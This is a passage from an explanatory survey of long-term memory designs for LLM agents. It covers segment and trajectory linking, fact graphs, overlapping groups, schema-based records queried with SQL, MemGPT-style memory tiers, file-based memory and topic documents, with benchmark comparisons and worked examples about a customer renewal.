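φ(A, B) = 0.8 · s(A, B) + 0.2 · J(A, B)

Here s is the similarity of the two embeddings, and J is the number of entities that A and B share divided by the number that either mentions. If φ between a new message and the current segment is at least 0.60, the message joins the segment. If φ is 0.325 or less, the message starts a new one. If φ is in between, a language model decides.

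Suppose the current segment mentions Northgate, Dana Ruiz and the renewal. The similarities here are invented:

| New message | s | J | φ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does Northgate's discount need approval? | 0.70 | 1/4 | 0.61 | Joins the segment |
| Elm Street asks about weekend repairs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | The model decides |
| Error E-47 again | 0.35 | 0 | 0.28 | Starts a new segment |

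Shared names can add at most 0.2, so even a message that mentions exactly the same entities needs a similarity of 0.5 to join without the model's approval. The weights are not critical, since varying them changed MemSIF's LoCoMo score by at most 2.8 points.

When a segment is complete, the program finds the three trajectories that match it best, and a model judges whether the segment continues the event or task in any of them. The segment joins the best compatible trajectory, or starts a new one if none is compatible. Ideally, all six Northgate conversations from January to April end up in one chain, so a question about any of them leads to the rest.

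MemSIF also extracts facts, writing some immediately and others only when a question calls for them. The ones it writes immediately belong to types the designer listed in advance, such as preferences and task states. Luo and colleagues have a good reason for waiting on the rest, since a message's importance may not be clear until a question is asked. When GPT-4o rated messages from LoCoMo without seeing the questions, 424 of the 970 questions that depended on at least one critical message had one that it did not consider clearly worth keeping.

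A late fact becomes permanent only if it has enough support from the history and enough demand from questions. The support score is the average similarity of the supporting statements multiplied by (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of separate places in the history where they appear. This score must reach 0.45. The demand score works the same way with questions. A fact that appears in only one place gets a support score of 0, however important it is. If the free weekend repairs came up only on 16 March and fall outside the listed types, MemSIF will have to retrieve them from the original conversation each time.

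The LoCoMo results with DeepSeek-v4-pro, leaving out the adversarial questions, were:

| Method | Single-fact questions | Questions combining facts | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemSIF | 91.8% | 78.3% | 85.74% |
| SimpleMem | 90.1% | 75.5% | 83.45% |
| LightMem | 83.0% | 80.5% | 81.15% |
| Full context | 85.5% | 76.0% | 80.92% |
| xMemory | 81.7% | 66.7% | 75.38% |
| Raw-history retrieval | 80.5% | 50.3% | 71.18% |
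| Mem0 | 65.5% | 48.8% | 58.47% |

MemSIF beat SimpleMem by 2.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 5.03. LightMem did better than MemSIF on questions that combine facts, which the trajectories should help most. MemSIF's lead over the best competitor was larger with weaker models, at 5.78 points with Qwen3-32B and 8.79 with Qwen3-4B. A strong model can evidently do some of the linking itself when it reads the evidence.

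Luo and colleagues also looked at the 186 questions whose evidence lies far apart in the conversation, where MemSIF beat the best other system by 8.30 points, or about 15 questions. They got this result with Qwen3-4B, a very small model, so it is weak evidence of how much DeepSeek-v4-pro would gain. Removing the trajectories lowered the small model's overall LoCoMo score from 75.6% to 70.1%, and its score on questions about time from 69.5% to 59.1%.

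### Facts and skills in PlugMem

*PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph whose main nodes are whole facts instead of entities. The graph links each fact to the concepts it mentions. It also stores skills, which are short instructions such as how to find the lowest price on a shopping site, and links each skill to the goal it serves. Microsoft Research's *From raw interaction to reusable knowledge*, a summary for general readers, presents this choice of unit as the main difference between PlugMem and memories that store text chunks or named entities.

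The search first finds facts whose embeddings are close to the question's. A model reads them and names further concepts to follow, and the program collects the facts linked to those concepts. These two steps repeat until the evidence seems sufficient or the search reaches a limit. Another model call then condenses the results into a short note.

| Version (LongMemEval, Qwen2.5-72B answering) | Correct answers | Tokens given to the answering model |
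| --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 62.4% | 107,000 |
| Raw-history retrieval | 63.6% | 3,743 |
| PlugMem | 75.1% | 363 |
| PlugMem without the structuring step | 62.8% | 311 |
| PlugMem without the condensing step | 72.4% | 9,479 |

The structuring step adds 12.3 points, a clearer measurement than most because everything else in the system stayed the same. The figure of 363 tokens slightly understates PlugMem's cost, because a model also has to read the longer retrieved text to condense it.

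### Each system leads in its own paper

The developers of Zep, PlugMem and MemSIF all report results on LongMemEval-S:

| System | Answering model | System's score | Full context in the same test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zep | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| PlugMem | Qwen2.5-72B | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| MemSIF | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 55.2% |

These figures can't rank the three systems, because the answering models differ and MemSIF's test omits the questions a system should decline to answer. The full-context scores that the systems beat are also all far below Qwen3.5-27B's.

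In Hu and colleagues' experiments, xMemory beat full context with each of three models, by 9 to 12 points of F1. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, it scored below full context with each of three other models. The models, settings and scoring method all differed, so the conflict doesn't mean that either team made a mistake. A company choosing a memory system can't assume that it would get either result.

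### When should one item belong to several groups?

MemSIF assigns each segment to one trajectory, and xMemory assigns each fact to one group. But the finance director's approval on 6 April belongs to both the Northgate renewal and the company's record of discounts. OSU-Mem, which Chen and Sun (2026) describe in *When Does Overlap Help?*, allows such overlap. It groups the steps an agent has taken by entity, tool, subgoal and similarity, and one step can be in up to five groups.

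When groups overlap, the search has more ways to reach a step. If a step is in one group, which the search selects with probability 0.5, the search can reach the step half the time. If the step is in two such groups and the selections are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Chen and Sun note that groups compete for the same places, so the true gain is smaller.

Grouping can hide a useful step because the program compares the question with each group's average embedding. Suppose the question is (1, 0), and a group has one useful step at (1, 0) and four other steps at (0, 1). The group's average is (0.2, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the question. A plain search over individual steps would score the useful step at 1 and rank it first.

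Chen and Sun tested both effects on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, after joining short records into longer ones. Overall, OSU-Mem was no better than plain embedding search. They then separated the questions by whether the steps needed for an answer shared a tool and an entity. Where the steps shared both, overlapping groups helped at every budget. Where they shared neither, the gap to plain search depended on how much text the search could return:

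| Token budget | OSU-Mem against plain search, nothing shared |
| --- | --- |
| 64 | +0.8 points |
| 128 | −2.3 points |
| 256 | −12.9 points |
| 512 | −36.4 points |

Only 17% of the questions were in the favourable group. The test is artificial, since Chen and Sun built each query from the embeddings of the steps it was supposed to find, and they measured retrieval without checking final answers. Still, a company can easily check the condition. Invoices and repairs that share an account number and pass through the same tool are good candidates for grouping, but loosely related emails are not.

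### What a wrong merge or a missed link costs

All these designs depend on a model to judge whether two things belong together. Sheverev and colleagues conclude that HippoRAG-style graph memories work only as well as their extraction, and that many errors now come from extracting entities rather than from searching the graph.

Suppose another customer, Harbor Dental, also has a clinic on an Elm Street. If the model merges the two clinics, a search for Northgate's terms returns Harbor's as well. In Graphiti, if Harbor pays for weekend repairs, the model may also treat that as a contradiction and put an end date on Northgate's free ones. Northgate would then get a bill for a Saturday visit, and the graph's history would wrongly show that the exception had expired.

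Chen and Sun had a milder version of this problem. Their program treated generic strings such as "user" and "search" as shared entities, which linked unrelated tasks and reversed the result of one experiment, so that overlapping groups did worse than separate ones when they should have done better. They fixed this by adding the name of the source record to each string. A company could do the same with account numbers.

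When a link is missing, the facts beyond it are still correct, but a search that follows links can't reach them. If the conversation of 16 March mentions only "Elm Street", and nobody has told the agent that Northgate owns that clinic, the graph has no path from Northgate to the repairs. Longer paths are more likely to be missing a link. If the model records each link independently with probability 0.9, a path of two links is complete 81% of the time and a path of three 73%.

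If the model merges names more readily, it will miss fewer links but make more false ones. For contracts, cautious merging is probably better. When a link is missed, the agent can still use ordinary search, which may find the fact, whereas a false merge can put one customer's terms in another customer's contract. The connections to source messages help with repairs, but only once somebody has noticed an error.

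## What changes when memories are stored as records with fixed fields?

Graphs and hierarchies link facts, but each fact is usually still a sentence that a model has to interpret again for every question. In a store of records, a model instead interprets each message when it arrives and uses it to fill in the fields of a schema. The designer writes this schema, a fixed list of entity types, their fields and the values each field may hold. MemSIF's list of fact types to write immediately is a small schema.

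Petrov and colleagues describe a memory built entirely from records with fixed fields, the product of their company xmemory (not the hierarchical xMemory). Its schema specifies what the system must keep, what it may drop and what the model must never guess. A summarization prompt can include the same instructions, but a program cannot easily check whether the model followed them. With a schema, a program can flag an empty required field as an error.

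### From one sentence to two records

In the paper's example, a user reports trying the database Postgres, finding it too slow, and switching to Redis, another database, for the session store (the part of a web service that tracks who is logged in). The schema has an entity type called ServiceConfig with three required fields, so the model writes two records:

| component | database | status |
| --- | --- | --- |
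| session store | Redis | active |
| session store | Postgres | rejected |

To find out which database the session store uses, the agent runs a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
SELECT database FROM ServiceConfig
WHERE component = 'session store' AND status = 'active';
```

The query returns Redis, or Postgres if 'active' is replaced with 'rejected'. A current model would probably get both answers from the original sentence too. Records become useful when there are hundreds of messages about dozens of components, because the query checks every row, while a top-k search returns only a few passages.

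Of the six kinds of question that people ask of a memory, counting and absence gain the most from this. If the sterilizer company keeps one record per renewal, a single line lists every renewal that lacks an approval:

```
SELECT customer FROM Renewal WHERE approved_by IS NULL;
```

An empty field could still mean that the finance director refused or that nobody has asked, so the schema needs a separate status field to distinguish the two.

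### Turning a question into a query

Customers and salespeople don't write SQL, so a model has to translate their questions. Luo, Tian and colleagues trace both the use of databases as an agent's memory and the use of models to write SQL to work from 2023. Petrov and colleagues point out that translation is much harder with real company databases, which may have thousands of columns with cryptic names. They cite Spider 2.0, a 2024 benchmark built on such databases, where the best agents solved about 21% of the tasks. That figure is now old. The main cause of failure, matching a word in the question to the wrong column, is easy to avoid in a memory because its designer can choose a few flat tables with plain names, arranged around the questions the agent will ask.

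A database rejects a query that names a column that doesn't exist, so the program can ask the model to try again. But a valid query with the wrong meaning still runs. For example, if the model leaves out the condition on status, the session store appears to use both Redis and Postgres. Someone can find this mistake afterwards because the log contains the exact query and its result.

An agent can also query records without SQL. In *VideoJSON* (2026), an agent answers questions about very long videos by writing a short Python or Bash program for each question and running it over one record per minute of video. The same paper describes SAG, which stores events and entities in tables and joins them through shared entities. For Northgate, such a join could connect the Elm Street clinic's repairs to the renewal without a stored graph.

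### Objects, then fields, then values

The difficult part is filling in the records correctly. xmemory does it in three stages. A model decides whether the text contains an object of a given type, then which of the object's fields the text mentions, and then what their values are. After each stage, a program checks the result, for example that a date field contains a date or that a required field has a value. If a check fails, the model repeats only that stage. It can also ask the user, or record the value as unknown.

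Take Dana Ruiz's message of 9 February, which accepted the price and 10% off, "but only this year". With a Renewal type, the stages might go like this:

| Stage | Question to the model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Does the message concern a renewal? | Yes, Northgate's |
| Fields | Which fields does it mention? | Price, discount, end date of the discount |
| Values | What are they? | $48,000; 10%; 31 December |

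If the schema requires an end date and the model omits it, the check fails and the model rereads the message. The model is therefore much less likely to drop the qualifier, which was missing from Mem0's facts. But Dana didn't say whether "this year" ends in December or in March, when Northgate's budget year ends. The date field can hold only one of these dates, and either would pass the check.

Newly extracted values go through two temporary workspaces, one for the current request and one for the session, where the program assembles objects whose details are spread across several messages. The permanent store keeps earlier versions of each record and a link to the session it came from.

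Petrov and colleagues justify the stages with a calculation. A model that writes a record in one pass produces the fields in sequence, so the probability that all m fields are correct is

P(record correct) = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₘ

where qᵢ is the probability that field i is correct, given that the earlier ones are. With 20 fields and q = 0.97, this is about 0.54. If every field gets a second attempt when it fails, its probability rises to 1 − 0.03² = 0.9991, and the whole record's to about 0.98.

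The second figure depends on the checks catching every error and on the model being as likely to succeed on the second attempt as on the first. Both are unrealistic because a plausible wrong date passes any format check, and a model that misread a sentence once may well misread it again. If the checks caught only half the errors, the record would be right about 73% of the time.

All these steps increase the number of tokens needed for writing. The company still estimates that a text-based memory uses 3.15 times as many tokens overall as xmemory, assuming ten questions per stored message. It assumed the token use for each operation rather than measuring it. Xmemory was assigned 10 units to write and 1 to read, and text was assigned 3 and 6, so the ratio is (3 + 60) / (10 + 10). If writing a record took 100 units, the ratio would be 63/110 and the text store would use fewer tokens. The ratio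 would also be lower for a support desk that never looks at most old messages again, because it would have far fewer than ten questions per message.

### What the information-loss argument proves

Petrov and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust summaries and embeddings. Let X be the original history, Z whatever the memory stores in its place, and A the answer to some future question. Then

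I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

I(A; X), the mutual information between A and X, measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. The inequality, a standard result called the data processing inequality, holds whenever a program computes Z from X alone, so processing the history cannot add information about the answer.

Suppose someone asks whether Northgate's discount also applies next year, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Dana's message settles the question, so it contains one bit of information about the answer. The stored fact "Northgate gets 10% off for paying in advance" fits both answers equally well, so it contains none. No search method or stronger model can recover the missing bit from that fact.

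The inequality holds for every kind of constructed memory, including xmemory's own records. In the session store example, the user gave a reason for dropping Postgres, but none of the three fields records it. If somebody proposes Postgres again next year, the agent can report that the team rejected it, but not why. Petrov and colleagues concede in an appendix that extraction also commits the store to one interpretation, so an error in writing to it does more damage than an error in reading from it.

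They add that checks reduce the uncertainty about the right record, because conditioning on extra signals never raises entropy. The inequality holds, but the reduction is zero when a program computes the check from the message alone, because such a check adds no information about what the message means. Retries help because models read imperfectly. Comparing the message with older records can add new information.

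The inequality also doesn't imply that a model will answer better from the longer text. ContextFact's store held less information than the LoCoMo conversations it came from, yet Qwen3.5-27B answered more questions correctly from the store. Whether the lost information matters depends on which questions people ask later, so it is safer to keep the source text and search it when the records have no answer. A top-k search also leaves out information, but only for that one answer, because the text stays in the store.

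*MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Huawei's system of the same name, in which the model fills in the fields of a schema. The system also stores each episode of a conversation as a separate entry, as a fallback for whatever the schema omits.

### The company's results

xmemory published three tests. The extraction test uses insurance claims, from which each system must fill in a claim header, a policy, a list of insured items and a description of the incident. The figures are averages over ten runs:

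| System | Fields (F1) | Objects fully correct | Claims fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.01% | 81.02% | 38.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.40% | 83.56% | 42.00% |
| xmemory | 96.97% | 86.61% | 50.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 97.17% | 89.24% | 61.67% |
| xmemory with an LLM judge checking the output | 97.53% | 90.42% | 62.67% |

The columns differ so much because each one is stricter than the last. An object counts as correct only if all its fields are, and a claim only if all its objects are. The published percentages match a test of 30 claims with 118 objects, about four objects per claim. If each object independently has a 0.904 probability of being correct, all four are correct with probability 0.904⁴ ≈ 0.67, close to the measured 62.67%.

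Even the best version stored at least one error for more than a third of the claims. An exact query returns a wrong value with nothing to mark it as wrong.

In a single pass, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as xmemory's best version. The one-point difference is three correct claims in 300 attempts, well within the variation between runs. On this test, switching from GPT-5.5 to Gemini gained 23.67 points with no special architecture, while adding the judge to xmemory gained 12.67. The paper nonetheless concludes that architecture matters more than model strength alone.

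The advantage is much larger in the two tests of memory. One covers four invented domains: a company's staff, a university, a hospital and a bank. A series of messages adds, changes, clears and deletes facts. For example, a system has to follow two changes of employer and a change in a company's name to answer which company Alice Smith works for now. The score is F1 again, but calculated over facts instead of words. If the right answer is two companies and the system names one of them plus a wrong one, it has one correct fact, one false and one missing.

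In the other test, friends describe their shared lunches in ordinary sentences, and the questions include how much one person owes another.

| System | Changing facts (F1) | Shared lunches (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xmemory | 97.10% | 95.2% |
| Mem0 without graph | 87.24% | 54.9% |
| Cognee | 86.18% | 68.0% |
| Mem0 with graph | 86.07% | 59.1% |
| Supermemory | 80.49% | 73.75% |
| Zep | 80.16% | 25.7% |

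The percentages in the first column are based on about 123 facts. xmemory's answers contained 117 of them and one false claim. Answers from Mem0 without its graph contained 106 of them and 13 false claims. Most of the other systems' mistakes were about current state, such as a job title that had since changed.

Both tests suit records unusually well. The company generated the messages from entities and fields it had already defined, so xmemory had a schema matching every question, while the other systems had none. Petrov and colleagues say that the tests are deliberately structured and that they compare products as sold, with no baseline of hybrid search and reranking. The tables also lack a baseline that reads the full history. The closest substitute is the consumer apps of the big AI companies, which have their own memory and tools. They got about 92% on the shared lunches, about three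 points behind xmemory.

### Evidence from other teams

Petrov is also xmemory's chief executive. The company raised $4 million and was running a closed beta, according to Pulse 2.0's news item *xmemory*. One investor, Alexey Dosovitskiy, also advised on or reviewed the paper. The company has published its test data and invited the makers of rival systems to rerun the comparison, but no outside team appears to have published a test of the product.

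*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) introduces an independent benchmark of tasks that people solve by organising their notes, such as keeping a ledger of who paid for whom. Its main set has 51 scenarios of at least 250 messages each. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain retrieval of ten passages scored 0.06 on average, Mem0 scored 0.30, and an agent that organises its own notes in text files scored 0.59.

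On the ledger tasks, though, that agent scored only 0.16 and both other systems scored 0. The agent had skipped payments, recorded them twice or made them up, and wrong arithmetic was rarely the cause. In one case it recorded an €18 payment twice, as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub". In another it invented a €15 sandwich. A schema with fields for payer, amount and purpose would accept all of these rows. A program could flag two payments of the same amount by the same person, but it would also flag two real rounds of drinks that cost the same.

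The agent handled the vast majority of messages correctly, but one wrong payment is usually enough to spoil the final settlement.

Shutova and colleagues also gave the agent a hint describing how a person would organise the notes, roughly a schema without the checks. The hints helped Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ledgers, but DeepSeek-v4-flash, a smaller model, still solved none. Across the benchmark, hints made more difference than the choice between Mem0 and the note-keeping agent.

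Similarity search can be a poor record of unfinished work. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-235B could keep track of what it still had to do for the user over a long task. Given the task description, the last two exchanges and the five most similar earlier ones, the model succeeded in 0 and 2 of 128 episodes in two settings. With Mem0 it never succeeded, and with the whole transcript it succeeded 38% and 50% of the time. Most failures were omissions, but the model also repeated work it had already done, because a similar passage doesn't show whether a task is finished. A status field is meant to record that, but these figures are only for setups without one.

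Liang and colleagues compared two modes of MindMemOS, one with a schema and one that stores free-form facts. On LoCoMo, the schema mode scored 94.03% and the free-form mode 87.60%. On PersonaMem, which tests how well a system adapts to its user, the schema mode scored 70.63% and the free-form mode 67.74%. The schema mode was far better at suggesting new ideas that fit the user (47.3% against 17.2%) but worse at applying preferences to new situations (73.7% against 82.5%). The modes also search differently, so the schema may not explain all of these differences.

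### Starting and changing a schema

A company rarely has to invent its schema from scratch. Petrov and colleagues recommend importing a small part of an existing one, such as the sales database's, and starting with only the fields needed to answer important questions. If there is no existing schema, they suggest collecting questions that people expect to ask, having a model propose entities and fields, and testing whether it can translate each question into a query. For example, answering "Which renewals still lack an approval?" requires an approval field in the renewal record.

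The choice of fields affects accuracy even in a simple memory. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested whether LangMem, a memory library, could pick up habits that users showed in their work but never stated. Rewriting two fields of its schema so that the model looked for recurring patterns raised the pass rate by 7.1 points, though there were only 20 cases per version.

Repeated questions about something the memory doesn't store show that a field is missing. Suppose the sterilizer company notices in April that several customers have free weekend repairs and adds a field for them. Petrov and colleagues treat this as a versioned migration, in which the company updates the schema, prompts and checks together, then rereads old conversations to fill in the new field and marks any value it can't recover as unknown. If the company had deleted the conversations after extraction, it couldn't fill in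 any values this way, and the Elm Street exception of 16 March would be permanently lost.

MindMemOS automates the search for better fields. Liang and colleagues started with a schema for one user that had a name and two changeable properties, mood and habits. The program keeps ten variants of the schema. At each step it builds a new memory with each variant, scores the resulting answers to a group of training questions, and keeps the best-scoring variants. A model then uses the errors to propose new fields, while the program mixes fields from different variants and sometimes drops rarely used ones.

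After 60 steps, the schema had grown from two changeable properties to 49. Separate records of activities the user took part in and decisions to start or quit a hobby had replaced the vague "habits." Accuracy on 393 new PersonaMem questions rose from 61.07% to 64.63%, or 14 more correct answers. That is a small gain for roughly 600 memory builds, each on about a twelfth of the training data. To isolate the schema's effect, the team had switched off the fallback for text outside the schema, which they say necessarily lowers the scores.

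### Where fixed fields fit badly

Some researchers reject fixed-field records altogether. *FluctlightDB* (2026) argues that memory is made up of episodes, not typed rows joined by keys. The new kind of database it proposes stores each episode with its context and source, and a search spreads from a cue through associated episodes. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) compares five kinds of database and finds that none, including relational databases, has all four capabilities it considers necessary for a well-governed memory.

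Petrov and colleagues make a narrower claim than the one these critics attack. They recommend records for exact facts, current state, counts and absences, and leave broad recall of a subject to ordinary search. They also accept that designing a schema takes work and that wrong facts can pass every check. Northgate's price, discount and delivery date fit fields easily. Its weekend exception fits only if somebody thought to create a field for it, or if the record has a free-text field for exceptions, which a model has to interpret like any other sentence.

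## Can an agent keep its own memory files, or learn what to store?

An agent that writes its own notes doesn't need a field for Northgate's weekend exception, because it can add a line when the exception comes up. But the model has to decide what is worth recording, where to put it and when to rewrite it. Some researchers leave these decisions to a general-purpose model with good instructions, and others train a model to make them.

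### A small block in the prompt and two stores outside it

MemGPT gave the model this control in 2023. Packer and colleagues divide the prompt into three parts:

- The system instructions explain the memory and its functions. The model cannot change them.
- The working context is a block of text of fixed size for key facts, which the model edits by calling functions.
- The message queue holds the recent conversation. Its first entry is a summary of the messages that no longer fit.

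Outside the prompt, recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage keeps longer text that the model chooses to save. The model searches both by calling functions, which return results a page at a time. It can trigger another run as soon as a result arrives, so it can search, read and search again before it replies.

When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the program inserts a warning. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) compares newer methods with a MemGPT-style agent whose warning includes the sentence "Save anything you will need later to your working context or archival memory now." When the window is full, the program removes the older messages and merges them into the summary.

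If the model copies Northgate's price into the working context but not the weekend exception, the exception remains only in recall storage, and the agent again has to search for it.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when given a summary of the sessions and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the messages. But at about a dozen messages per session and the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, the full history was roughly 3,000 tokens and would have fit in GPT-4's 8,000-token window. The result shows that searching the messages works better than relying on a lossy summary, but not that MemGPT works better than reading all of them.

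MemGPT's developers continued the work as Letta, which Zhou and colleagues list among the external memories that agent frameworks rely on.

### Ordinary files

Many current products use text files instead of the special stores. Anthropic offers a memory tool to programmers who build on Claude. Claude replies with a command, such as a request to view the directory /memories, and the programmer's application carries it out and returns the result. Anthropic's 2025 documentation lists six commands: view, create, replace a passage, insert a line, delete and rename. After Dana Ruiz's message, Claude might open a file on Northgate and replace "15% off" with "10% off, this year only".

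When the memory tool is in use, Anthropic automatically adds a prompt instruction telling Claude to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress in case of an interruption. According to the *memory tool* documentation, the tool works with every model from Claude 4 on.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads two kinds of notes at the start of each session. People write instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes "auto memory" from their corrections and preferences. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main auto memory file load then, according to *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal website.

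Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. If two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Claude treats these files as context, so it isn't guaranteed to obey them. To reliably block an action, a team needs a hook, a program that runs before the agent uses a tool. The rule in Du's example, never to call the production database directly, belongs in a hook.

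Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how companies that run many agents can keep memories as files in shared stores. An agent might have read-only access to the organisation's store but read and write its own user's store. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version.

Other agents work in a similar way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps lasting facts in one file and daily notes in others, and searches them by keyword and, optionally, by embedding. Before it compacts a long conversation, it saves important context to these files. An optional background process, called dreaming, later condenses the daily notes into long-term memory. *From context to dreams* (2026), an article by engineers at the software company Red Hat, also lists OpenAI's Codex among the coding agents with their own memory.

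The same article describes a case in which an agent misjudged what to save. The engineers asked OpenClaw to research weather services and recommend one for a project called Beacon. In the next session, the agent had no record of the project, although it had saved names and preferences in other tests. With a Mem0 plugin, which extracts facts after every turn, it continued from where it had stopped. The failure is realistic because support conversations are full of details that look temporary, but this was a single short task, and OpenClaw's developers could presumably fix the problem by changing the instructions.

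### One document per topic

Files don't reduce fragmentation by themselves. If an agent appends a note for each conversation, Northgate's terms end up in six daily files, much as they were in six chunks. A topic document instead collects what the agent knows about one subject. The note template in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) requires one section per topic, and the agent must merge new text into an existing section rather than start a second one with the same name.

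This makes it more likely that a search returns everything the agent needs. In the earlier example, a search that found each of Northgate's six terms with probability 0.8 found all six only 26% of the time. If one document holds all six, a search that finds the document with probability 0.8 returns all of them 80% of the time. An agent that sees a list of files can probably do better, because it only has to recognise the customer's name.

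Much of the risk moves to the write path. If the model files each term in the right document with probability 0.95, the document contains all six 74% of the time. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 59%, still more than twice 26%. But a misfiled term stays misfiled for every later question, while a failed search affects only one answer.

Infini Memory (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is built around such documents. It collects new information in a buffer and consolidates it into the documents later. It scored 64.7% on MemoryAgentBench, but plain hybrid search with Qwen3.6-27B reached 64.8% on the same benchmark in the *Memory Tax* tests, so the score is hard to interpret without a simple baseline run under the same conditions.

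*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative test. Its system, SoMem, archives every message unchanged. The agent writes topic documents about these messages in Markdown and chooses the subjects, headings and paragraphs itself. Each statement has a date and a reference to the messages that support it, and paragraphs can link to paragraphs in other documents. The agent also keeps a short file of preferences and standing requirements, which goes into every prompt.

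Ordinary code then derives other views of the same documents. It sorts the dated statements into a timeline, turns the links into a graph and lists the newest paragraphs. The model therefore edits each fact in one place and does not have to keep several copies consistent. The agent can search and read these files for up to 20 turns to answer a question.

Fu and colleagues built one memory from LoCoMo and then cut off the answering model, GPT-6 Luna, from parts of it. These are the shares of correct answers:

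| What the model could use | Single-fact questions | Questions combining facts | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of SoMem | 94.5% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| Without topic documents | 92.5% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| Without source records | 83.4% | 83.0% | 80.3% |
| Full context | 94.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Mem0 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% |

The topic documents helped most on questions that combine facts, where fragmentation does the most harm. They added 6.4 points on those questions (18 of 282) but only two points on questions about single facts. Removing the source records lowered the model's score by 11 points on single facts and barely changed it on questions that combine facts. Topic documents evidently bring related facts together but drop details, so the agent also needs the original messages.

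The agent in the second row searched only the original messages, several times per question, and scored 86.0%, higher than full context and five of the six rival memory systems in the test. The sixth, E-mem, scored 86.3%.

SoMem did less well on LongMemEval-S. It had the best overall score, 76.5% against LightMem's 74.5%, but it scored 58.7% on questions that combine several sessions, compared with 75.6% for LightMem, and was 15 points behind full context on updated facts. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the memory and answered the questions, SoMem rose to 83.5% on the multi-session questions and 90.2% overall. Much of the apparent weakness of topic documents was therefore probably due to GPT-6 Luna, which answered without extended reasoning.

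### Growth and bad rewrites

A topic document that works at first may not work two years later, because it gets longer with each conversation. A longer document takes up more of the prompt and is harder for the model to follow, as Anthropic's 200-line advice suggests, so the agent has to shorten or split it.

Every rewrite can lose information. Suppose the model rewrites the whole Northgate document after each conversation and keeps any given detail with probability 0.99. After 50 conversations, that detail survives with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. Replacing one passage at a time, as the memory tool allows, puts far less of the document at risk in each edit. Keeping the source records also makes a lost detail recoverable, provided somebody notices the loss.

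Rewriting can break links as well as facts. Fu and colleagues warn that a model editing freely may drop a reference to the evidence, or leave a link to a paragraph that no longer exists, without any visible error. SoMem therefore keeps the old version unless a program confirms that the source records are unchanged, that references and links lead somewhere and that dates are valid. These checks can't detect the loss of "this year only" from a sentence whose reference is still correct, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot guarantee accurate or complete content. An optional step tests whether the memory contains the answer to a factual question about each new interaction and triggers a repair if it doesn't, which would catch some omissions.

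The choice of topics also makes some questions easier to answer than others. One document per customer makes it easy to draft Northgate's renewal, but counting this quarter's discounts still requires opening every customer's document. A second document about discounts would help, but the agent would then have to keep two copies of each discount up to date. For counts like this, the records with fixed fields described earlier are a better choice.

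### A coding agent that searches unedited files

An agent can also use files without writing any notes. Coding agents are good at finding things in large folders, a skill that Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) use in *LongMemEval-V2*. The benchmark's questions cover what a web agent should have learned from up to 500 earlier tasks, or about 115 million tokens of recorded steps and screenshots.

AgentRunbook-C saves each recorded task to disk unchanged. When a question arrives, it prepares a workspace for Codex, which runs GPT-5.4 mini. The workspace contains instructions for collecting evidence, an overview of the stored tasks, and a script for viewing or searching part of a task. Codex looks through the files, then writes a short note and selects the relevant parts of the recordings. A separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers the question from that selection.

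| Method | Correct, 100 tasks | Correct, about 500 tasks | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding search over pieces of the recordings | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| The same, with written notes on each task | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 |
| Codex without the aids | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 |

AgentRunbook-R, the team's other method, has a model write separate stores of events and notes and search them with several queries.

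The coding agent beats the best ordinary retrieval by about 24 points, but the comparison is uneven because the retrieval methods used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B wherever they needed a model to write notes or queries. In a fairer preliminary test, GPT-5.4 mini already had the right recordings. It answered 65.3% of questions when the recordings were in its prompt and 89.7% when it inspected them as files through Codex. It used more reasoning effort in the second case, which may explain part of the difference.

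Most of the benefit comes from the coding agent itself. On the longer histories, the three aids raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, about six questions, though they cut about 46 seconds from the time per question. Removing the helper script raised accuracy on these histories from 70.1% to 71.8%.

The evidence on fragmentation is weaker, because the average question needs only 1.4 recorded tasks and none needs more than five. The test mostly measures whether the agent can find one relevant task among a very large number and read it closely. A company could reasonably let an agent spend two minutes collecting the terms of a renewal, but a clinic waiting in a support chat would not accept that delay.

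### Training a model to decide what to store

All these systems rely on a prompt to tell the model what to save. Reinforcement learning replaces some of that guidance with training that makes the model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward.

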